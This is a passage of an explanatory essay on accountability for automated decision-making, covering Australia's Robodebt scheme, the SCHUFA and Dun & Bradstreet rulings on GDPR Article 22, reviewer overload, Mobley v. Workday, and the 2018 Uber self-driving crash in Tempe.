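People who paid lost just under $2,000 each on average. The government announced in May 2020 that it would refund them, and it had returned $707.9 million by the time the parties first settled. The $112 million was in addition to the refunds and mostly compensated people for the time the Commonwealth had held their money.

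The second settlement sets aside $475 million for compensation, up to $60 million for administration and $13.5 million for legal costs. People who made payments on an averaged debt can take a fixed $1,750 without proving any loss. Those who received one but paid nothing can take $1,000 if they show that it harmed them. Either group can ask for an individual assessment instead and receive up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. Beach also admitted a new group of claimants who became psychiatrically ill after the death of someone close to them, where a Robodebt had materially contributed to the death. On the estimates before him, the fixed payments will be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

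### Who answered, and when

From the start, each debt notice told recipients that they could seek a review. By 30 May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could reconsider a debt on its merits, had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. The Commonwealth neither stopped averaging nor appealed to a court, where a ruling could have settled the question for everybody. Losing in the tribunal did not stop the program, because each decision applied to only one person's debt and the Commonwealth kept sending notices to others.

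This makes Robodebt hard to place among the eight combinations. The program had high effective authority and high process autonomy. A debt challenged at the tribunal also had high accountability, which puts it in row 1. The scheme as a whole belongs in row 2 until late 2019, because no forum had yet made the government justify the averaging rule and bear consequences for it. A rating based on individual cases would have missed the scheme's low accountability, because the tribunal was working as intended.

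The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017. But the Ombudsman depended on the departments for information, and an anti-corruption inquiry later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the investigation.

Beach's judgment quotes at length the Royal Commission's findings on how the scheme came about. In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed a February 2015 minute to ministers stating that the proposal would need a change in the law. By 3 March, the proposal being prepared for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way income was assessed would not change. Cabinet approved the plan, and the budget package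 that contained it was expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

The Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had reversed. He had already apologised for the scheme in June 2020, when he was prime minister. The automated program played no part in these events. Officials and ministers had several chances to notice that the legal power was missing before the program sent any letters.

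The inquiry also increased what the Commonwealth had to pay. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a "massive" blunder. The Commonwealth settled without admitting liability. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class relied on these documents when they sought to reopen the settlement and allege misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which an official harms someone by acting in a way the official knows is unlawful, or with reckless indifference to whether it is lawful. The Commonwealth then agreed to a second settlement, almost five times the size of the first.

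A forum that could not award damages uncovered the evidence for a much larger payment by the Commonwealth. Beach thought it would have been "smooth sailing" to hold the Commonwealth responsible for its officials' conduct, and that a trial would mainly have been about what individual officials knew. Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether any official committed the wrong.

The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reports that by June 2024 the Public Service Commissioner had found that four serving and three former public servants had breached their obligations. Seven more inquiries were unfinished. Agency heads could impose penalties ranging from reprimands to demotions.

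The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which declined that month to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reproduces its reasons. The NACC thought significant new evidence was unlikely, considered repeated investigations oppressive to the individuals, and noted that it could not impose sanctions. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* describes how Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered that refusal after his appointment in December 2024 and concluded that an investigation was in the public interest. The hearings took place in private.

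On 11 March 2026 the NACC (2026) announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services while they prepared the 2015 Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, and ruled out referring anyone for criminal charges, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

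Both findings concern deceiving people whose job was to check the scheme, and neither treats raising unlawful debts as corrupt in itself. So by late 2026 the Commonwealth has publicly accounted for Robodebt and is paying for it, while the personal consequences for those who designed and approved it have been much smaller. After the findings, the government said in Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek's *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report* that it would move to table the Royal Commission's sealed chapter of referrals.

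### Whether a computer can make an official decision

The Amato orders refer to a "decision-maker", although a program had produced the demand. Australian courts had considered a related question the year before, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*.

Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest, according to HWL Ebsworth's *The ATO and when a Decision is not a Decision?* (2018). He asked the office to waive the interest. Harwood Andrews' *Automated processes* reports that a tax officer with delegated power keyed information into a computer template, which generated a letter. The letter, dated 8 December 2014 and issued under a deputy commissioner's signature block, appeared to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, about $318,000 less than he owed. The office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still had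 to pay more interest.

In May 2018 a majority of the Full Federal Court found for the tax office. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) explains that the majority thought no decision had been made, because a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but the officer had not concluded that the office should waive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, partly because he thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how agencies now make decisions. The High Court refused to hear an appeal that October (The Tax Institute, 2018), so the majority's view stands.

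If a decision requires a mental process, software cannot make one on its own, however reliable it is. This requirement can leave people worse off, although it appears to protect them. Pintarich could not rely on a letter that any ordinary reader would have believed. Someone who asks a court to review an automated refusal might likewise find that there is no decision to review, even though she has lost her benefit.

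Parliaments can avoid the problem with a deeming provision, a clause that treats a computer's decision as the decision of a named official. The Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 had one, section 6A, while Robodebt was running. It lets the head of the department arrange for programs to make decisions, and it treats those decisions as the head's own.

Deeming settles who legally made the decision. The applicant receives a real decision that she can challenge, and a person or office has to defend it. In Bovens's terms, deeming supplies an actor where there might otherwise be only a machine. The official, not the software, keeps the formal authority, and the law treats the program's output as an exercise of that authority even if the official has never seen the case.

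Robodebt illustrates the limits of deeming provisions, which treat a program's decision as the department head's. Such a provision can resolve the lack of a human decision-maker, but the decision is still subject to the limits that bind the department head, including the need for the evidence that the statute requires. The department head could not validly raise a debt from averaged tax data alone, so the program couldn't either.

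It also leaves open which decisions are suitable for a computer. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision-making* (2025), a set of instructions for drafters of Australia's federal laws, gives examples of evaluative decisions, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person or has made reasonable efforts. Senate committees look for provisions that would automate such judgements, and for systems that would apply fixed criteria where the law calls for attention to the individual case. That scrutiny might well have let Robodebt through, because whether a woman earned $500 in a particular fortnight is a question of fact. The problem was that the program had no evidence about that fortnight.

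Replacing a computer's decision with an official's own raises further difficulties. In its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), the Office of Parliamentary Counsel asks agencies to consider whether a tribunal can review the substituted decision, and how the power to substitute fits with any duty the official has to personally review other people's decisions. If a statute deems the computer's decision to be the official's but gives nobody a workable way to correct it, the official is accountable for a decision she cannot easily control.

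Deeming also does not establish that the official understands the program. A department head cannot read 433,000 debt notices, but she can ask what the program assumes about people who don't reply and what legal advice supports it. It therefore seems fairer to hold her accountable for the program's rule than for overlooking an individual file, though the department still has to correct the file.

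### Australia's unfinished reform

The Royal Commission called on the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services, according to *Use of automated decision-making by government* from the Attorney-General's Department. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The department consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025. In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of work on a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, but it has not yet produced legislation.

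Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026, and it remains before parliament. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that the bill would implement two of the Royal Commission's recommendations and require transparency, human oversight and rights of review. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would regulate automation that other laws authorise and would not create any new power to automate. Agencies would have to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected, and they generally could not automate discretionary judgements.

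A narrower duty takes effect sooner, on 10 December 2026. From then, organisations covered by Australia's privacy principles must disclose in their privacy policies when they use programs to make, or substantially and directly inform, decisions that could significantly affect people. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) adds that a policy must describe the kinds of personal information used and the kinds of decisions made, and that non-compliance may lead to civil penalties. The duty does not require an organisation to justify any particular decision.

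Chaney's bill would also prohibit unlawful automation, but Robodebt was already unlawful, and the department's own lawyers had raised the problem before the scheme began. A compulsory risk assessment would have helped only if it had brought their advice to someone outside the departments who could stop the scheme. A duty to explain might have helped more, because a notice stating "we have assumed that you earned $500 in every fortnight of the year" would have shown the woman who lost her job in December what was wrong with the calculation of her debt.

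## The SCHUFA ruling: a credit score that decides without a decision-maker

In the Robodebt scheme, the government both calculated the debts and demanded the money, but in consumer lending a credit agency often calculates the score and a separate lender uses it to refuse a loan. An applicant who asks for reasons may find that the lender doesn't know how the agency calculated her score, and that the agency denies having decided anything.

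A lender refused a loan to a woman in Germany, whom court documents call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that rates people's creditworthiness. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA produces a score by assigning a person to a group with similar characteristics, then using the group's past behaviour to estimate how likely that person is to do something in future, such as repay a loan.

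OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that it only supplied information to its contractual partners, who made the decisions.

She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She then appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

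### When a score counts as a decision

The answer determined whether SCHUFA had to comply with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

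The court examined three conditions, all of which have to hold before Article 22 applies:

- **There is a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. The court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness, partly because the regulation's preamble states that a decision "may include a measure".
- **It rests solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which the GDPR defines as the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.
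- **It has a legal or similarly significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied for a loan with an insufficient score, the bank refused in almost all cases.

In December 2023 the court held that an agency makes an automated decision by producing a score if a third party "draws strongly" on that score to establish, carry out or end a contract. Article 22 then prohibits the scoring unless an exception applies, even if the person concerned never objects. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

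The EU court looked at the score's effect on the applicant and, unlike the majority in *Pintarich*, did not require a mental process. It therefore did not matter whether anyone at SCHUFA had reached a conclusion about OQ.

The ruling also limits what a bank can achieve by having an employee approve each refusal so that the decision is not solely automated. The court looked at the earlier step, in which SCHUFA's program produced the score without human involvement. The score therefore still falls under Article 22 if the employee almost always follows it.

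The court didn't specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. Suppose an agency gives an applicant a score of 88 and sends it to two banks. One bank refuses everyone below 90. The other asks its loan officers to weigh the score against income and savings, and lends to 40% of applicants below 90. The agency has apparently made a decision about her at the first bank but not at the second, though its calculation was the same for both. Its legal duties therefore depend on how the banks use the score, which it may be unable to observe. An auditor could measure a bank's reliance by having officers assess some files without the score and checking how often their answers changed once they saw it.

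The court left OQ's own case to the Wiesbaden court, which had to determine whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The only provision that might authorise it was in the federal data protection act, and the Wiesbaden judges doubted that it was sufficient because it regulated the use of scores, not their production. If the provision is insufficient, SCHUFA has been scoring people in breach of the prohibition.

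### Influence that nobody answers for

The court supported its broad reading by arguing that the narrow one, which treats a score as mere preparation for the bank's decision, would leave a "lacuna", or gap, in legal protection. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If only the bank made a decision, OQ could not demand this information from SCHUFA. She might be able to demand it from the bank, but the bank generally would not have it.

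The gap exists because formal and effective authority belong to different companies. The bank has the formal authority to refuse the loan, but the agency has most of the effective authority over the individual applicant, because her score nearly always determines the outcome. If only the company with formal authority is accountable, the agency does not have to answer for its influence. When the applicant asks why she was refused, the bank can truthfully point to her low score, while the agency can truthfully say that it refused nobody. She cannot find out from either of them whether the score was based on a mistake.

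In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) describe a similar failure in public bodies. They imagine a human resources employee who relies on a program that rates CVs. Her managers encourage her to use it for everything, she has little time, and nobody has taught her that it is unreliable for some posts. She can honestly explain that the rating seemed the fairest method available, but no reasonable person would accept this as a good reason for rejecting a candidate. Loi and Spielkamp argue that answerability is only formal when the public can demand answers from a program's user but not from its developer.

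OQ's loan refusal belongs in row 4 of the eight combinations if a bank employee approved it, and in row 2 if the bank's computer issued it unaided. The bank's level of process autonomy did not affect the gap, because the employee would have had as little information about the score as the computer had.

The bank shares the effective authority with the agency, however, because it chooses the cut-off that the agency's score has to meet. If the bank that refuses everyone below 90 lowers its cut-off to 85, the applicant with a score of 88 gets her loan, even though the agency has changed nothing. Making the agency accountable for the score therefore gives her only part of what she needs, because an employee there can correct a wrong score but cannot grant the loan.

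The court's approach gives applicants a claim against the agency, which has the information behind the score. The court could instead have left the duty to explain with the bank, and lawmakers or regulators could forbid banks to rely on a score unless the agency supplies enough information to explain it. Applicants would then deal with one company, which could also reverse the refusal. But a bank may have little leverage over an agency that holds records on most of its customers, and applicants would get no explanation whenever the agency refused to cooperate.

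The same reasoning could apply well beyond credit. On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for other people to make, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. A program that ranks job applicants or benefit claims may have as much influence as a credit score if the person who receives the ranking rarely departs from it.

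### An explanation for a €10 phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as unable to afford it.

Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court held that this was not enough for her to understand her score. The judgment became final, but Dun & Bradstreet gave her no further information. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, the city refused, saying the company had already done enough. A forum had ruled in CK's favour, but the company had so far faced no consequences from the ruling.

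The score that Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, but the assessment made for the phone operator had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. An expert appointed by the Viennese administrative court thought she needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the company to list scores it had produced by the same rule over a year, so that she could verify all this.

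In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. It did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result.

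Suppose an agency starts everyone at 50 points, adds 30 for having no missed payments and adds 20 for living at the same address for three years. An applicant with no missed payments who, according to the agency's records, has lived at her address for two years scores 80. The agency can tell her that a third year would have raised her score to 100. She can then notice that the agency has the wrong moving date, even without the full formula. But only the phone company can tell her whether 100 would have been enough, because it chose the cut-off.

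This kind of explanation is as easy to falsify as the claim about equal weighting, so someone has to be able to check it. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the result it disclosed and the one it used. A company that considers the necessary information a trade secret must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever granting it would compromise a trade secret.

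Together, the two judgments close much of the gap. An agency whose score largely determines an outcome has to explain the score, and it can no longer refuse on grounds of secrecy without review. The remaining weakness is delay. OQ waited more than five years from her complaint to the court's ruling, and CK waited more than five years after winning a final judgment to learn what it required.

### Proposals to change Article 22

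On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The draft rewrote Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It also specified that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would make the contract exception easier for lenders to use. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

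Member states moved away from this change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft of the member states' first compromise text no longer contained the proposal to weaken Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists no change to Article 22 in its summary of GDPR changes.

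Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin only after its members agree on their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), published on 10 November, still describes the changes as proposals. Article 22 therefore has not changed since the court interpreted it, and the final text could differ from the Council's.

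### Twenty-nine seconds per signature

A bank could respond to the SCHUFA ruling by requiring a loan officer to review every score before acting on it. Whether this returns the decision to a person depends on what the officer knows and how much time she has. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026), a theoretical preprint, analyses this problem in the case of computer code written by AI agents, which an employee must approve before release. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that their analysis applies wherever people individually approve large numbers of automated decisions.

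They define authority as the formal right to trigger a decision, and capacity as the ability to understand its basis and how it might go wrong in the time available. A responsibility vacuum exists for a decision D if D has occurred and no person or organisation E has both:

Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ¬∃E [Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D)]

A reviewer can understand everything she approves as long as decisions arrive no faster than she can properly check them. Romanchuk and Bondar claim that once the rate of decisions exceeds this limit by some factor, which depends on the type of work, reviewers stop examining the code and approve whatever has passed its automated tests.

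Suppose a loan officer must approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day. Without breaks, she has about 29 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can do 48 a day, and G is about 21 times H. The bank would need 21 officers to check everything. With one officer, at least 952 files a day would be signed without a proper check.

Psychologists have run experiments on deference to algorithmic advice, but the arithmetic does not depend on people deferring. If a regulator later asks who approved a particular loan, the bank's records will show which employee had formal authority to approve it, but not whether she studied the file or just clicked a button.

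Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that adding automated tests makes the vacuum worse. Reviewers with limited time can read a list of passed tests faster than the code itself, so they rely more on the tests and examine the code less. This is plausible, but quality wouldn't necessarily fall. Better tests could catch more errors than a tired reviewer would, even if reviewers more often approved code they didn't understand.

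The preprint contains no measurements of real reviewers, and its case study uses schematic examples. Romanchuk and Bondar maintain that their argument needs no empirical calibration because decisions can arrive faster than any fixed capacity to check them. That supports the existence of a limit, but not their further claim that checking collapses abruptly once reviewers pass it. The loan officer could spend ten minutes on each of the 40 riskiest files and use her remaining 80 minutes to sign the other 960, at five seconds each. She would then have both the authority and the capacity to make 40 of the decisions.

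Their definition also fits OQ's case, where the main problem was secrecy rather than volume. Even with a whole day for a single application, a bank employee could not have checked the score, because the agency kept its factors and weights secret. The employee had the authority to decide the application but lacked the capacity to check the score. The agency had that capacity but no authority over the decision. An officer with 29 seconds per file faces a different limit, because more information would not help without more time.

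Romanchuk and Bondar see three options for an organisation in this position. It can slow its decisions until people can check them. It can make someone responsible for the results of a whole batch or system, without pretending that she examined each case. Or it can let the software decide and accept liability as an organisation, though they concede that this abandons individual responsibility for particular decisions. The second option is probably the most useful for the bank, because an executive, like the department head in Robodebt, can answer for a rule without reading every file. She can also change the cut-off or stop using the score.

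### Suing the vendor and equipping the overseer

When software has decisive influence over a decision without accountability, American law makes its supplier answerable, while European law tries to give the person overseeing it real control.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through websites that used Workday's software, and every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that its customers made the hiring decisions, a defence similar to SCHUFA's.

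In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco allowed much of *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed. American discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents, and she held that Workday could be an agent if employers had delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting or advancing candidates. She distinguished software that takes part in the decision, as Mobley alleged, from software that merely applies an employer's criteria. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the tools had discriminated.

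The agency theory holds the company with effective authority responsible, and employers remain answerable for what their agents do. But the theory depends on delegation. A bank that buys a score from SCHUFA may never have asked SCHUFA to refuse anyone, so SCHUFA could argue that it is not the bank's agent. The EU court's test depends on how strongly the bank relies on the score, so it can cover a supplier that never agreed to make decisions. The remedies also differ. Mobley's claim could lead to damages for discrimination, while the GDPR entitles an applicant to an explanation even if nobody discriminated against her.

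The EU's AI Act focuses on the person who receives the software's output. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and recruitment. Developers of such systems must design them so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on them, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

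These duties do not yet apply. The EU adopted an amendment on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and the later one to AI built into regulated products.

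Article 26 would help the human resources employee whom Loi and Spielkamp describe, because she lacked training and had little freedom to depart from the program. It would do less for the loan officer with 1,000 files, who could be well trained and fully authorised and still have only 29 seconds for each. The article sets no minimum time per case, though regulators could reasonably treat adequate time as part of the "necessary support". They would then need to ask banks about each overseer's daily number of files as well as their training.

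## The Tempe crash: a safety driver who answered for a system she barely controlled

Unlike the loan officer with 1,000 files, who has too many decisions to check, the safety driver of a self-driving test car may have none for hours and then a few seconds to prevent a death.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors charged only her, although Uber had made most of the decisions about how the car would behave.

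### From detection to impact

The car's software used radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to detect objects. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted its path. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault.

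| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
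| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also failed to predict her path because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. It then assumed that an object classified as "other" would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane.

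Suppose a woman crosses a road at 4 feet per second, and the software records her position each second as 4, 8 and 12 feet from the kerb. It could use all three positions to predict that she will soon be 16 feet out, in front of the car. If it reclassifies her every second, it has only her latest position and can't calculate her speed, so it may predict that she will stay at 12 feet. Herzberg was walking across the road for the whole 5.6 seconds, but the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

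### A one-second delay and a disabled brake

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software did not warn the driver when the delay began.

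After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and begin to slow the car gradually, even if braking harder would have reduced the speed of impact. Vasquez therefore got her first warning 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The delay was probably not the main reason the car failed to stop. Under Uber's limits, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up to full strength, and only 1.2 seconds remained. Immediate braking would have reduced the speed of the impact, but preventing it required the software to predict Herzberg's path sooner.

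Volvo had fitted the car with its own system for detecting pedestrians, warning the driver and braking automatically. Uber's setup switched this off whenever the car drove itself. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its factory braking system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car missed Herzberg in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Uber evidently thought the system was worth having, because after the crash it changed its own radar frequency,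 worked with Volvo on which braking command would take priority, and then kept the factory system on.

### How Uber managed the risk

Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to the driver, after installing a tablet that made logging simpler. The change let Uber run more cars with the same staff, but left nobody to notice if a driver stopped watching.

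A camera faced the driver, and Uber's rules banned phones. But managers rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber therefore knew that some drivers used their phones, and it had probably missed others because it checked so rarely.

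Uber's test division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or manager dedicated to assessing the risks of road tests. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test, so no state official reviewed the division's safety arrangements beforehand.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it made changes that Vasquez had no power to make. It put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second delay and made the software keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time.

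### Who faced charges

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, found no basis for charging Uber as a company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded not guilty. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors did not charge any of Uber's managers or engineers.

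The plea changed what the law held Vasquez responsible for, from causing a death through criminal negligence (negligent homicide) to recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury (endangerment). Endangerment does not require proof that the defendant caused a death.

The crash belongs in row 1 of the eight combinations. The software decided how the car moved, it had run without intervention for 19 minutes, and an identifiable person answered to a court. A well-governed system would get the same rating, because the accountability column records whether anybody answered, but not whether that person had much power over what went wrong.

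### The double bind

The design rule for responsibility, authority and ability grew out of earlier work on industrial accidents. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) describe a *responsibility-authority double bind*, in which people are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to do what they think is necessary. Others can blame them in hindsight whatever they choose.

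Managers at one nuclear power plant, for example, required workers to follow written procedures exactly, but the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. A worker given a bad procedure would be at fault either for disobeying it or for the result of following it. Workers coped by "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said", as one of them put it.

Software that gives advice can create the same bind. Suppose a program recommends a diagnosis, and the doctor remains responsible for the patient. She can be blamed for rejecting a correct recommendation or for accepting a wrong one. Woods and colleagues argue that the program has taken over effective authority in such cases, even if everyone calls its output advice.

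Vasquez's position only partly fits the definition. She had formal authority to take over from the software at any moment, and could do so by braking, steering or accelerating. But she had no authority over her working conditions, such as whether a colleague sat beside her or whether the car's factory-installed automatic emergency braking was on.

Uber's instructions also made it hard for drivers to know when to brake. The company expected them to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. A driver who saw the car approaching a pedestrian at full speed had to guess whether the software was about to respond. She might spoil a test needlessly by braking early or hit someone by waiting. This was a defect in how Uber designed the job, but it hardly excuses Vasquez, because only a driver who was watching the road could have faced the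 dilemma.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way. People blame her for a failure she had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who built and managed it. Unlike a double bind, which exists before anything goes wrong, a moral crumple zone appears only when people assign blame.

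One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generators. Operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full, so they mistakenly shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident but chose not to shut the reactor down to fix it. Early newspaper reports still blamed human error, meaning the operators' mistakes.

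Elish published her article while Vasquez was still waiting to learn whether she would face charges, and it opens with the Tempe crash. The criminal case matches Elish's concept in one respect, because all the punishment fell on the person nearest the accident.

The official investigation, by the NTSB, was much less one-sided. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. Other factors it cited were Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. The NTSB examined Uber more closely than any other forum did, but it could only make recommendations, not punish the company, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in suits for damages.

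### The case against the driver

The concept of a moral crumple zone applies only if people blamed the operator for more than she controlled. The evidence against Vasquez is considerable.

She had accepted a job that was mainly watching the road. Uber had given her three weeks of training, which covered sudden takeovers and used motorised dummies to prepare drivers for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked there 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and the final glance lasted about five seconds.

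Records show her personal account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no such activity. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to the show and looking at work messages on a company phone.

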